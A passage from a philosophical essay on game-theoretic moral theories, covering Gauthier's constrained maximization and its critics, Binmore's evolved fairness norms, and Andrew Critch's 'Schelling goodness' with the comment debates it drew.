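Rawls had also connected justice with rational choice, but he imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or interests. Gauthier points out that nothing distinguishes these people from one another, so they have nothing to bargain about and one person could choose for all of them. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can offer.

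### A bargain without force

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier limits what people may do before they bargain. Suppose Strong and Weak can each produce 4 alone, or 12 together, which they can share however they like. Strong could also force Weak to work for him. He would then get 7 and Weak 1, and the rest would be wasted because forced labour is inefficient. If this is the disagreement point, they can gain 4 by bargaining. They split it equally, so Strong gets 9 and Weak 3. Weak has then agreed to serve Strong for less than she could produce alone.

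Gauthier's *Lockean proviso* excludes this starting point. It forbids people to better their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The disagreement point is therefore 4 each, and the bargain gives them 6 each. Gauthier's argument for the proviso is meant to be strategic. Weak accepted 3 only because Strong was forcing her to work, so once he stops, she has no reason to keep the agreement.

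Gauthier proposes *minimax relative concession* as the rule for the bargain. Each person first claims the most they could get without leaving anyone worse off than at the disagreement point. Their relative concession is the fraction of their possible gain over the disagreement point that they give up, and the rule makes the largest such concession as small as possible. For two people, this is equivalent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the earlier example with three projects, you and the stranger would each give up about 36 per cent of your possible gain. If Luke and Matthew used the rule with Braithwaite's disagreement point, Luke would get four evenings in 11.

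Gauthier thought that equally rational people would not expect each other to make larger concessions than they would make themselves. But if Matthew can get 13 evenings in 14 under Nash's rule, it is unclear why he should accept seven in 11 under Gauthier's. *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism* (Moehler, 2016) reports that by 2013 Gauthier himself had rejected the orthodox approach and relied on a revised one to justify his rule. Moehler agrees that the orthodox theory can't justify the rule.

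### Why keep the bargain?

If Strong and Weak have no court to enforce their agreement, each may gain by breaking it. Gauthier argues that they should therefore become *constrained maximizers*. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair joint plan if she expects that the others will do theirs and that she will be better off than if nobody cooperated. A *straightforward maximizer* always makes the choice that is best for her, given what she expects others to do.

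This argument would be simple if everyone could see everyone else's disposition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, two constrained maximizers would get 3 each, and any other pair would get 1 each. But Gauthier assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing.

Suppose that people judge each other correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that one person's mistakes are independent of another's. If you are a constrained maximizer and meet another, you both judge correctly and cooperate 81 per cent of the time. You cooperate while the other person defects 9 per cent of the time, and the reverse happens another 9 per cent of the time. You both defect the remaining 1 per cent of the time. Your average payoff is therefore 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89. Against a straightforward maximizer you average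 0.9, because you get 1 if you recognise them and 0 if you don't.

A straightforward maximizer averages 1.4 against a constrained one (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), and gets 1 against another of their own kind. The middle columns of this table show the average payoffs when half the population is constrained:

| Judgments that are correct | Constrained maximizer | Straightforward maximizer | Constrained share needed |
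|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | Any |
| 90% | 1.90 | 1.20 | More than 6% |
| 80% | 1.78 | 1.40 | More than 17% |
| 70% | 1.66 | 1.60 | More than 42% |
| 60% | 1.52 | 1.80 | No share is enough |

Below about 63 per cent, nobody gains by being a constrained maximizer, however many other people are. Sugden notes that Gauthier's argument needs enough translucency and enough constrained maximizers, and that Gauthier supports these conditions only with informal speculation about real people. Gauthier accepts that someone surrounded by straightforward maximizers would do better to be one too.

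The calculation also treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If you and a stranger are *both* choosing a disposition, and people judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, your average payoffs are:

| | Stranger is constrained | Stranger is straightforward |
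|---|---|---|
| You are constrained | 2.76, 2.76 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| You are straightforward | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

If you both become constrained, neither of you can gain by switching alone, but the same is true if you both stay straightforward. Gauthier has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. The first equilibrium is better for both of you, as in Hi-Lo, but you will become constrained only if you think there is more than a 17 per cent chance that the stranger will.

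### How close is this to choosing a policy?

Suppose you choose first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the stranger sees your choice before making theirs. If you cooperate, even a stranger who follows evidential decision theory will defect and take 5, because they already know what you did. A constrained maximizer will cooperate and get 3. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a detailed critique of Gauthier's theory, compares constrained maximization with updateless decision theory. An updateless stranger would also cooperate if you would have defected had you not predicted their cooperation. Both theories can require you to do something that no longer benefits you, because it is part of a good general policy.

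But in Gauthier's argument, being constrained benefits you because other people notice and treat you differently. A causal decision theorist could accept this as a reason to become constrained, if she could change her disposition. Under functional decision theory, you should cooperate with an exact copy even if neither of you can observe anything about the other. Newsome's distant reasoners can't observe each other either. If reasoning alone doesn't let them judge each other correctly more than 63 per cent of the time, Gauthier's argument gives them no reason to be constrained in this game.

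The theories also differ about people who always cooperate. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates with them and gets 3, while an agent who chooses the policy with the highest payoff defects and gets 5. Carlsmith thinks this is an awkward result for Gauthier, who recommends being constrained because it leads to higher payoffs. You could fix this by letting constrained maximizers exploit such people, but the theory would then look less like morality.

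### From a good disposition to a good act

Gauthier argues that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Carlsmith doubts this. In his example, an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you inclined to tear out some of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" in the next four hours. You press it and go home with the money, and then your roommate shouts "Eureka!" It was clearly rational to acquire the disposition, but it doesn't seem rational to act on it by tearing out your hair.

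This case differs slightly from Gauthier's because the money never depended on whether you would go through with it. If the eccentric had paid you only after predicting that you would go through with it, a supporter of functional decision theory could say you should, for the same reason they would give for taking the box with the bomb. Carlsmith says he is happy to keep some agreements that no longer benefit him, and doesn't much mind whether people call this rational.

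He finds it harder to accept that agreements nobody made can be binding. Gauthier's moral rules are those people *would* have agreed to in a particular kind of negotiation. But you would have agreed to many things in some imaginary situation. If the eccentric had offered you enough, you would have agreed to tear out your hair today, but that gives you no reason to do it now. So Gauthier needs to explain why his imaginary negotiation matters more than others. Updateless agents face a similar problem in deciding which of their earlier beliefs to judge a policy by, but at least they might once have held those beliefs.

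In 2013 Gauthier answered that society comes as close as possible to a voluntary association when people follow the rules they would have agreed to. Carlsmith replies that this may appeal to liberals, but an egoist need not want to live in a voluntary association or anything like one.

By 2013 Gauthier had also changed his account of rationality. Hurley explains in a review of Gauthier's collection *Rational Deliberation* that Gauthier came to reject the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". He now held that rational people should do their part to bring about a Pareto-optimal result. If two people both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets a payoff 2 lower than they could have had without making anyone worse off, and he thought it implausible to call this fully rational.

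This makes cooperating rational in itself, so the step from disposition to act is unnecessary. But a causal decision theorist can reply that "we would both be better off if we both cooperated" is about what *we* should do, and each player still has to decide what *I* should do. Sugden's football coach faced the same problem.

Gauthier also came to think that personal benefit is only one source of reasons. A true friend helps her friends because they are her friends, and someone who helps them only for what she can get misses the benefits of friendship. He thought morality was similar. This picture of moral life is more attractive, but it no longer derives morality from the reasons of people who care only about their own goals.

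### Does the starting position assume what it should prove?

Strong gets 7 by forcing Weak to work but would get only 6 from the bargain under Gauthier's proviso, so he has no reason to sign it if he cares only about his own payoff. Weak could refuse any bargain that gives her less than 6, but Strong could equally refuse any that gives him less than 9. Each would then try to commit first, and Gauthier needs a reason for Weak's commitment to prevail.

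Gauthier replies that an agreement based on force is unstable, because Weak will stop complying when Strong stops forcing her. This gives agreements without force a real practical advantage, but Strong can keep his whip within reach. Gauthier accepts that someone like Weak may have to acquiesce to a forced arrangement, but distinguishes this from complying with a fair agreement. He also admits that his defence of the proviso assumes that people are equally rational, and that superior technology can upset this equality. Carlsmith finds this concession strange, since morality ought to cover people with better technology.

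Threats cause a similar difficulty. Gauthier says that rational people wouldn't carry out a threat that hurt them as well as the victim, so threats shouldn't affect the disagreement point. But he also says that people can bind themselves to cooperate even when defecting would benefit them more, so it isn't clear why they couldn't bind themselves to carry out threats. Carlsmith prefers another of Gauthier's arguments, that everyone might be better off if nobody made threats. That would give many people a reason to ban threats, but someone especially good at making them might reasonably expect to lose from a ban.

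Gauthier's starting position therefore seems to depend at least partly on the moral idea that people shouldn't profit from force. This idea is very plausible, but if he needs to assume it, he has not derived it from rational bargaining.

### People with little to offer

Carlsmith describes two men, Big and Little, who can each produce one happy day for himself or two for the other. If they cooperate, they get two happy days each. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big is an egoist, he will do this, because Little can't offer him anything better. The proviso doesn't protect Little, since it applies only between people who mean to cooperate.

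Moral status can also depend on how well you judge other people's intentions. Suppose you judge most people correctly 90 per cent of the time but a skilled con man only 60 per cent of the time. Gauthier's theory may then give most people a reason to deal fairly with you but give the con man none.

Gauthier accepted that some of those who can't contribute, including animals and people with severe congenital disabilities, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Other philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, say their social contract covers only part of morality, so there may be other reasons not to torture a deer. Gauthier can't easily add such reasons, because he is trying to show what people have reason to do even if they care only about their own goals. He can say that people who cooperate often grow fond of each other, and that kind people will protect the weak. Both claims may be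 true of human beings, but they depend on how people happen to feel.

The theory can also give the wrong reasons for a correct verdict. Suppose an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun. Gauthier can say that the egoist has acted against the terms of an agreement that would have benefited him. On this account, the homeless man's suffering matters only because it would have made him demand a rule against beatings. Carlsmith used to find this objection nearly decisive, but now finds it somewhat less persuasive. If reasons depend on what people care about, it is hard to see what else you could say to give an egoist a reason to stop.

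Carlsmith still thinks that people who keep agreements they would have made can prevent wars and build civilizations. He suggests calling this "cooperation" instead of "morality", partly because of what happens to Little. He also warns against assuming that very capable agents, such as advanced AI systems, will be kind to weaker ones just because they understand game theory.

### Binmore's evolved sense of fairness

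The economist Ken Binmore also built a moral theory from game theory, but without Gauthier's special disposition, in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998). He thought Gauthier's cooperators violated the logic of game theory, since a player who prefers to defect will defect. Sugden defends Gauthier on this point. If payoffs describe what people would choose when nobody else's choice is involved, it is at least consistent to say they might choose differently in a game.

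Binmore argues that people can cooperate without acting against their own interests, because they usually meet again. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the threat of permanent defection is enough to make a selfish person cooperate if the chance of another round is always more than 50%. But cooperation is only one of many equilibria, so a group needs a way to settle on one. Binmore thinks norms of fairness evolved, biologically and culturally, to do this, because groups that could quickly agree on an efficient equilibrium did better than others.

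A model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows how equal sharing might spread without anyone reasoning about fairness. People meet in pairs and each claims one-third, one-half or two-thirds of a cake. They get what they claim if the two claims add up to no more than the whole cake, and nothing otherwise. More successful strategies become more common. From most starting points, the whole population ends up claiming one-half. But it can also get stuck with half the people claiming one-third and the other half claiming two-thirds. Both groups then average one-third, because people who claim two-thirds get nothing when they meet each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the model, the population didn't get stuck this way in the cases tried when people were somewhat more likely to meet others who made the same claim.

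Unlike Gauthier, Binmore doesn't claim that a norm's origin gives it authority. If Luke and Matthew live in a town where neighbours share the evenings equally, Binmore can explain how the custom helps them avoid a quarrel and why Matthew would suffer if he broke it. But he can't show that Matthew would be wrong to prefer a custom that gave him more.

Binmore avoids most of the objections to Gauthier because he isn't trying to prove that everyone has reason to be moral. But the process that sustains fair norms can also sustain terrible ones. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed that almost any norm can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. Honour killings, for instance, may persist partly because they deter outsiders from insulting a family. On Binmore's account, someone who condemns the practice can propose a better equilibrium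 and appeal to feelings that others share, but the killers have not violated any higher standard.

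## Moral verdicts as answers in a coordination game

On Binmore's account, someone who condemns a custom can appeal only to feelings that other people share. The mathematician Andrew Critch has proposed a much larger audience for such appeals. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which he posted on LessWrong in February 2026, he imagines asking the members of every plausible civilisation whether something is good or bad, with each trying to give the same answer as all the others. If they would say "good", he calls it *Schelling-good*, though he stresses that this doesn't mean it is good.

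### From a question to its Schelling version

Suppose you have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow during the day, but neither of you has named a place or a time. In one version, you have lost your phone, and the other person may think you can still read their messages. In another, all the networks in Paris are down, and each of you knows that the other knows it. Critch expects you to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but with much more confidence in the second, because you both know that each of you is trying to guess what the other will choose.

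He uses this kind of game to define an operation on questions. For a population P and a multiple-choice question Q, the Schelling version of Q, written S(P,Q), is the question of which answer would be most common in P if everyone answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer.

This can differ from what people would say if you simply asked them Q. Critch recalls communities where people trying to match each other's answers would clearly have called premarital sex "bad" rather than "good", although most people there were having it. Suppose 70 of the 100 adults in such a town privately see nothing wrong with it, but everyone expects everyone else to say "bad". A secret poll would come out 70 to 30 in favour, but if you offered a prize for matching the most common answer, all 100 would say "bad".

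Adding people can make the majority's answer easier to predict. Suppose that each of several strangers in Paris independently has a 60 per cent chance of going to the Eiffel Tower and otherwise goes to Notre-Dame. With one stranger, a guess of the tower has a 60 per cent chance of being right. With 11 strangers, the chance that most of them go there is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

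Critch adds what he calls the *Schelling participation effect*. Walking across Paris is tiring, so you might stay at your hotel unless you are at least 70 per cent sure of finding people. You would then stay in if you were meeting one stranger but go out if you were meeting 11. The others can make the same calculation, so they become more likely to go. That gives you another reason to go. The effect needs an obvious starting assumption about how many people will go. If you had expected only one of the 11 to bother, you would have stayed in, and so might they.

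Which answer is obvious depends on the population. A commenter who has lived in Paris most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the point from which France measures its roads. Critch welcomed the example. He thinks much of the hard work in moral reasoning comes from belonging to several populations with different Schelling answers and having to balance them.

### Asking every plausible civilisation about stealing

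The *cosmic* Schelling version of a question, C(Q), is S(G,Q), where G contains the members of all plausible civilisations. They have no landmarks in common, but all their civilisations survived. Like Newsome's logical reference point, C(Q) depends on what distant reasoners would expect of one another, but Critch specifies the game they are playing and the answers they can give.

Nobody has to tell the aliens about the game, because C(Q) is about what real beings would say in an imaginary situation. You can likewise know, without falling off a cliff, that you would probably drown if you did.

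The verdicts are also modest. "Stealing is bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan, and the plan might still be worth carrying out. Critch assumes little more about the word "good" than that calling a behaviour good tends to encourage it, compared with calling it bad.

He defines stealing as taking resources across the boundary of an agent that is capable of mutual coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He then argues as follows:

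1. It is easy to see why a civilisation would discourage stealing. Its members can't carry out complicated plans if the things they need keep disappearing.
2. It is hard to see how a civilisation could openly encourage stealing. Everyone would have to spend a great deal on guarding their resources from everyone else.
3. This difference is easy to notice. The case against stealing is short and general, while the case for it needs special circumstances.
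4. Beings who are trying to match will expect one another to notice the difference.
5. They will therefore answer "bad".

Much of the support for the first two steps comes from what Critch calls *scale invariance*. If people in a village don't steal from each other, the village does better. The same is true of villages in a country, and would be true of civilisations in a federation. A norm that helps at every scale should lead to larger populations, which supply more of the respondents in G.

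The answer can depend on what is counted. Suppose that a hundred civilisations, each with a billion members, approve of stealing, while a federation with a trillion members condemns it. The federation has about 91 per cent of the individuals, but if it and each civilisation had one vote, "stealing is good" would win by 100 to 1. Critch counts individuals, which favours norms that help a population grow. One commenter thought that Critch was giving too little weight to bacteria, and to single agents that have consumed their whole planet, if one counted by resources instead.

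The respondents don't have to follow a norm to recognise it. In one of Critch's examples, about 1 per cent of the cosmos follows the norm "X is good", about 99 per cent has no norm about X, and almost nobody follows "X is bad". If it is easy to work out that "good" is the more useful norm, it could still be the Schelling answer. (Critch notes that experimenters have already used coordination games to find out what people in a group regard as acceptable.)

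A reader might object that this definition of stealing already guarantees the verdict, since few people would approve of taking things without permission and disrupting everyone's plans. Critch largely accepts this. He wants the moral part of the argument to be so simple that everyone expects everyone else to find it, and he thinks the interesting part is how these expectations then reinforce one another.

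### When the easy answer is wrong

The weakest step is from the fourth to the fifth. The matching game has two equilibria because everyone in G could match on either "good" or "bad". A population that answered "good" to every question would match perfectly.

A short argument against stealing is probably a better clue than a habit of saying "good", because beings from different planets are more likely to share the argument. So "bad" is a sensible guess. But the guess depends on how alien minds look for clues, which we can't infer from the usefulness of a norm.

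Critch argues that C(Q) almost always has an answer, because a tie would require exactly half of the population to say "good". He says that if you can't tell which answer is more common, you should conclude that you don't know the answer, not that there isn't one. This is right if the population has a definite pattern of expectations. But when two patterns would each sustain themselves, the definition of C(Q) doesn't determine which one the imaginary game would produce, even if neither is close to a tie.

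One of his own examples shows the difficulty. Suppose that beings in G have three different reasons for their verdicts:

| Share of G | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
| 70% | Good | Difficult |

If you simply asked them, 80 per cent would say "good". In the matching game, the beings who understand the difficult reason will still say "good" if they are confident that enough others understand it. If they fear that few others do, they may switch to "bad", because the more popular of the two simple reasons supports it.

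Critch thinks beings like us might miss the difficult reason and wrongly guess "bad", which he sees as a sign that moral questions can be hard. But the beings who understand the reason might also say "bad" if they doubted one another. In that case, if the difficult reason is correct, 80 per cent of the cosmos would converge on the wrong verdict despite privately holding the right one.

Adding more beings wouldn't necessarily help. In a large population, mistakes in different directions cancel out, but a shared mistake becomes more likely to prevail. If each of 101 beings independently had a 60 per cent chance of making the same moral mistake, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that a majority would make it, the same numbers that made the Eiffel Tower a good guess.

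Critch considers whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. He says the American Schelling answer is that punishment is bad. He speculates that the cosmic answer is the same, but finds this harder to argue for because sex and gender depend so much on the biology of our species. Many past societies would have converged just as easily on the opposite answer, but if such punishment is wrong, it was wrong in those societies too.

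Critch also considers the objection that he is projecting human intuitions onto aliens. His main defence is that he asks what civilisations need to function, rather than what aliens like. He also suggests looking for cases where the cosmic verdict might disagree with ours. Both are reasonable precautions, but people may be poor judges of such cases. *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of "good", includes the thesis that human morals fail badly outside ordinary experience.

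### Wei Dai's civilisation without thieves

Wei Dai objected in the comments that stealing may be an important moral subject only for beings like us. When one of the AI agents he uses to write software goes wrong, he shuts it down and takes back its resources, and his agents do the same to agents of their own. He imagined a civilisation made entirely of agents like these, all serving one central mind, which had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Asking permission there would often waste resources. Its members might think stealing was good, or never think of it as a moral question.

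Dai concluded that "stealing is bad" depends on two facts about us. We can't make other people share our values, so they have a motive to steal and we have a reason to object. And a human thief can't simply create loyal agents to make full use of what the thief takes.

Critch first asked how often Dai intervenes, and said that if Dai took over after more than half of the tokens (small pieces of text) that an agent produced, calling it a separate agent would be a bit strange. Dai answered that this was beside his main point. He thought Critch had picked stealing because humans care about it, and had assumed that other civilisations would try to converge on the same questions.

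Critch denied both. While working on a mathematical description of agents, he had noticed that wherever agents last for long, something tends to protect the boundaries between them and their surroundings. He then looked for an English word for taking things across a boundary and found "stealing". He also hadn't assumed that real aliens want to agree with us about stealing, since both the question and the wish to agree are premises of the thought experiment.

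This answers part of the objection. The members of Dai's civilisation could say that "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer even if they never worry about theft themselves, just as many non-Christian Americans can say which Christian values their neighbours would converge on. But they would say so only if they thought most of G consisted of civilisations more like ours. Critch treats a society without internal divisions as an exceptional case. If such societies cooperate better, they might also grow larger, and his argument from scale would then give them more votes.

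Another commenter suggested that Dai isn't stealing, because his agents don't currently have resource boundaries or rights. That would preserve the verdict but make it less informative, since a ban on crossing boundaries doesn't specify who should have them.

Dai also found it odd to call a verdict a "norm" if it might not guide anyone's behaviour. Critch uses the word for any statement of the right kind, whether or not anyone follows it. By his standard, "you should eat three grams of uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays at 3:05pm" is a norm. So proving that something is a cosmic Schelling norm would not show that any civilisation follows it.

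Another commenter pointed out that a civilisation that robs only outsiders might reject the question itself. The commenter thought it would naturally call stealing from members of your own group "bad" and stealing from others "good" if you asked about each separately. Critch replied that groups belong to larger systems, which theft also harms. But he suspected that G might choose stealing from outsiders if you asked which of the two was *better*. The cosmic verdict can therefore depend on wording that G doesn't choose.

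### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Critch had already argued in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that it would be better to work out which norms a great many distant civilisations could accept than to bargain with them one at a time. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this all along. In the usual story of acausal trade, we simulate an alien civilisation that is simulating us, and each does something for the other. For instance, we make the paperclips they find beautiful, and they give some animals happy lives. Critch thinks this picture is wrong because simulating simulations takes a lot of computation and bargaining with each civilisation separately is inefficient.

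This may seem circular, because each civilisation's support for a norm depends on the others'. Critch's answer is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that two civilisations both respect some norm, and write □ for "it is provable that". Suppose the civilisations are disposed in such a way that

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

They will both respect the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true (□*x* → *x*). If there were a proof of *x*, they could extend it into a proof of □*x* → *x*, because that conditional is true whenever *x* is. Their disposition would then lead them both to respect the norm, so a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. This reasoning is itself a proof of □*x* → *x*, so they both respect the norm.

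So *x* holds, by the same self-supporting reasoning that led the programs to cooperate by finding proofs. But the proof works for any norm towards which the civilisations have this disposition. If *x* were the statement that they both refuse to draw spirals, they would both refuse to do so. The lemma shows how support for a norm can sustain itself, but we can't use it to predict which norm they will support.

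Critch's argument relies on boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Most people feel that "get my consent before entering my home" is a deeper rule than "copy this season's fashions", and he suggests that this is because the first rule protects a boundary. He also expects there to be norms that aliens should in some way obtain our consent before visiting Earth. He leaves the full argument for another time.

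An anonymous reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* accepts that abstract reasoning is more practical than simulation, but finds the role of boundaries far from clear. Human moral philosophy is probably biased by our circumstances on Earth, and most other civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we have never thought of. The reviewer also doubts that proofs are the right model, partly because searching for them is impractical.

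Dai asked why the civilisations would agree on norms instead of merging their utility functions. Critch answered that merging is risky. A partner might have exaggerated its preferences on purpose, and the two sides would have to decide whether to multiply their gains, as Nash did, or add them, as in Harsanyi's theorem. He concluded that they need norms about boundaries before they can merge. That is a good reason to want such norms, but civilisations that can't communicate would still have to guess the same ones.

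Civilisations that never meet pose a further difficulty. A commenter on the 2026 essay noted that Critch hadn't clearly shown why stealing from them would be Schelling-bad. Norms against theft help neighbours prosper, but no civilisation grows faster because of how it treats others it cannot affect. The commenter hoped that successful civilisations would extend their ordinary norms to this case. Critch expects that morality won't need a separate rule for it in the end, but he hasn't yet shown why.

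### Beings who have no vote

One commenter considered whether it is good or bad to exploit sentient beings who have no effective power, and thought the cosmic Schelling answer was "good". Critch disagreed, because any being might become powerless one day and would want a kind of insurance.

The value of this insurance depends on your risk of becoming weak. Suppose that under a norm of mercy you give up 5 units by not exploiting the weak, but avoid losing 1,000 if you become weak yourself. You should want the norm if your chance of becoming weak is above 0.5 per cent. A being that is confident of staying powerful has no such reason to want it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* makes a similar point about cooperation in general, and suggests that the norms of powerful beings should perhaps count for more.

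The commenter who raised the question observed that nobody powerful has come to stop what humans do to the weak on Earth. Critch thought it reasonably likely that someone is watching us, or that we will eventually meet aliens who will judge how we treated other sentient beings. The commenter replied that any watchers evidently don't care enough to intervene, and expected the first powerful aliens we meet to be even more ruthless than we are. Critch was less sure of this verdict than of the one about stealing. He also said mercy could be the Schelling answer even if few beings practised it.

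Critch's definition of stealing excludes some of the weak, since it covers only agents capable of mutual coordination. It also excludes stable predation and parasitism, because they don't upset anyone's expectations. Suppose a strong tribe has taken half of a weaker tribe's harvest every autumn for 500 years. Both tribes plan for it, so it may not count as stealing on this definition. Most people would say the weaker tribe still has a serious complaint, even after centuries of getting used to the loss. Critch could ask G about tribute as a separate question, but he would need a new argument, because the simple one about disrupted plans wouldn't apply. Gauthier's theory had a similar difficulty with people who have little to offer.

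Even when a weak being counts, a verdict with only two options doesn't show how much. In a discussion about grass, Critch argued that it matters a little, and that treating a very small value as zero can be dangerous when the numbers are large. Another commenter answered that if grass has any value, enough of it must outweigh a human. Critch pointed out that this doesn't follow if each additional patch adds less than the one before. For example, if the first patch is worth a thousandth of a person and each later one is worth half as much as the last, all the grass in the universe is worth less than a five-hundredth of a person. The verdict "grass matters" is compatible both with this and with a value that grows without limit. Newsome wanted to know how much distant people count, and a choice between "good" and "bad" can't provide that.

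### From Schelling-good to good

A commenter whom others address as Habryka asked why he should care that stealing is cosmically Schelling-bad, even if he were certain of it. He would rather follow his own considered morality, which sometimes tells him to go along with a focal point and sometimes doesn't. He also applied the method to the question of whether people should follow their own moral sense or the cosmic Schelling answer. He thought the Schelling answer to that question would be to follow their own moral sense, because the argument for doing so is simpler.

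Critch found this sensible. He doesn't think his theory closes the gap between what is and what ought to be, and he says that *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* doesn't offer the one true notion of goodness. He only wanted Habryka to include cosmic norms among his considerations. He thinks anyone with goals has some reason to do this, because beings who follow simple and widely acceptable norms will find more partners and make fewer enemies. Earth as a whole might also look like a promising partner to other civilisations.

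These reasons are practical, and they weaken when nobody is watching. A thief who is sure that no one will ever find out loses no partners. Most people would still call the theft wrong, because of what it does to the victim.

Critch suspects that when we call something good, other civilisations would take us to mean roughly that it *merits* encouragement from the point of view of minds trying to coordinate on shared norms. If "good" meant that, Schelling-goodness would be a good guide to goodness. But whether something merits encouragement is already an evaluative question. The people in the town could all agree that "bad" is the matching answer about premarital sex and still wonder whether premarital sex merits discouragement.

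A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, could accept everything Critch says about matching. For a realist, C(Q) is a fact about what certain beings would answer, like the fact that tourists in Paris would go to the Eiffel Tower. The realist would add that stealing could be wrong even if the whole cosmos had settled on "good". The reasoning that leads beings to say "bad" might still be evidence that stealing is wrong, since the harm theft does is morally relevant. But the evidence then lies in that harm, and, as with Newsome's axioms, agreement among beings who are predicting one another adds very little evidence.

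An anti-realist, who denies that there are such independent truths, could accept the same facts. Critch says he hasn't assumed realism, though his conclusions arguably amount to a limited form of it. For a given population, the answer is the same whoever asks, and no individual can change it, but it depends on there being minds to give it. Some anti-realists might think this is as objective as morality can get. Others would reply, as Habryka does, that they care about different things.

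Anyone who treats the answer as authoritative must also explain why it should come from this population. Critch suggests a way to make the choice of population less personal. You start with your own idea of the cosmic population, ask what populations the members of that population would consider, take the average, and repeat. A commenter warned that this might favour beings who think only of themselves. Suppose open-minded beings expect a population that is 90 per cent open-minded and 10 per cent solipsist, while solipsists expect only solipsists. If you start with 99 per cent open-minded beings, solipsists will be in the majority after seven rounds.

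Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members are aware of one another, so solipsism is unlikely to spread. That is a reason to expect few solipsists, but in the example they started at only 1 per cent and still took over, because the open-minded beings kept accommodating them without being accommodated in return.
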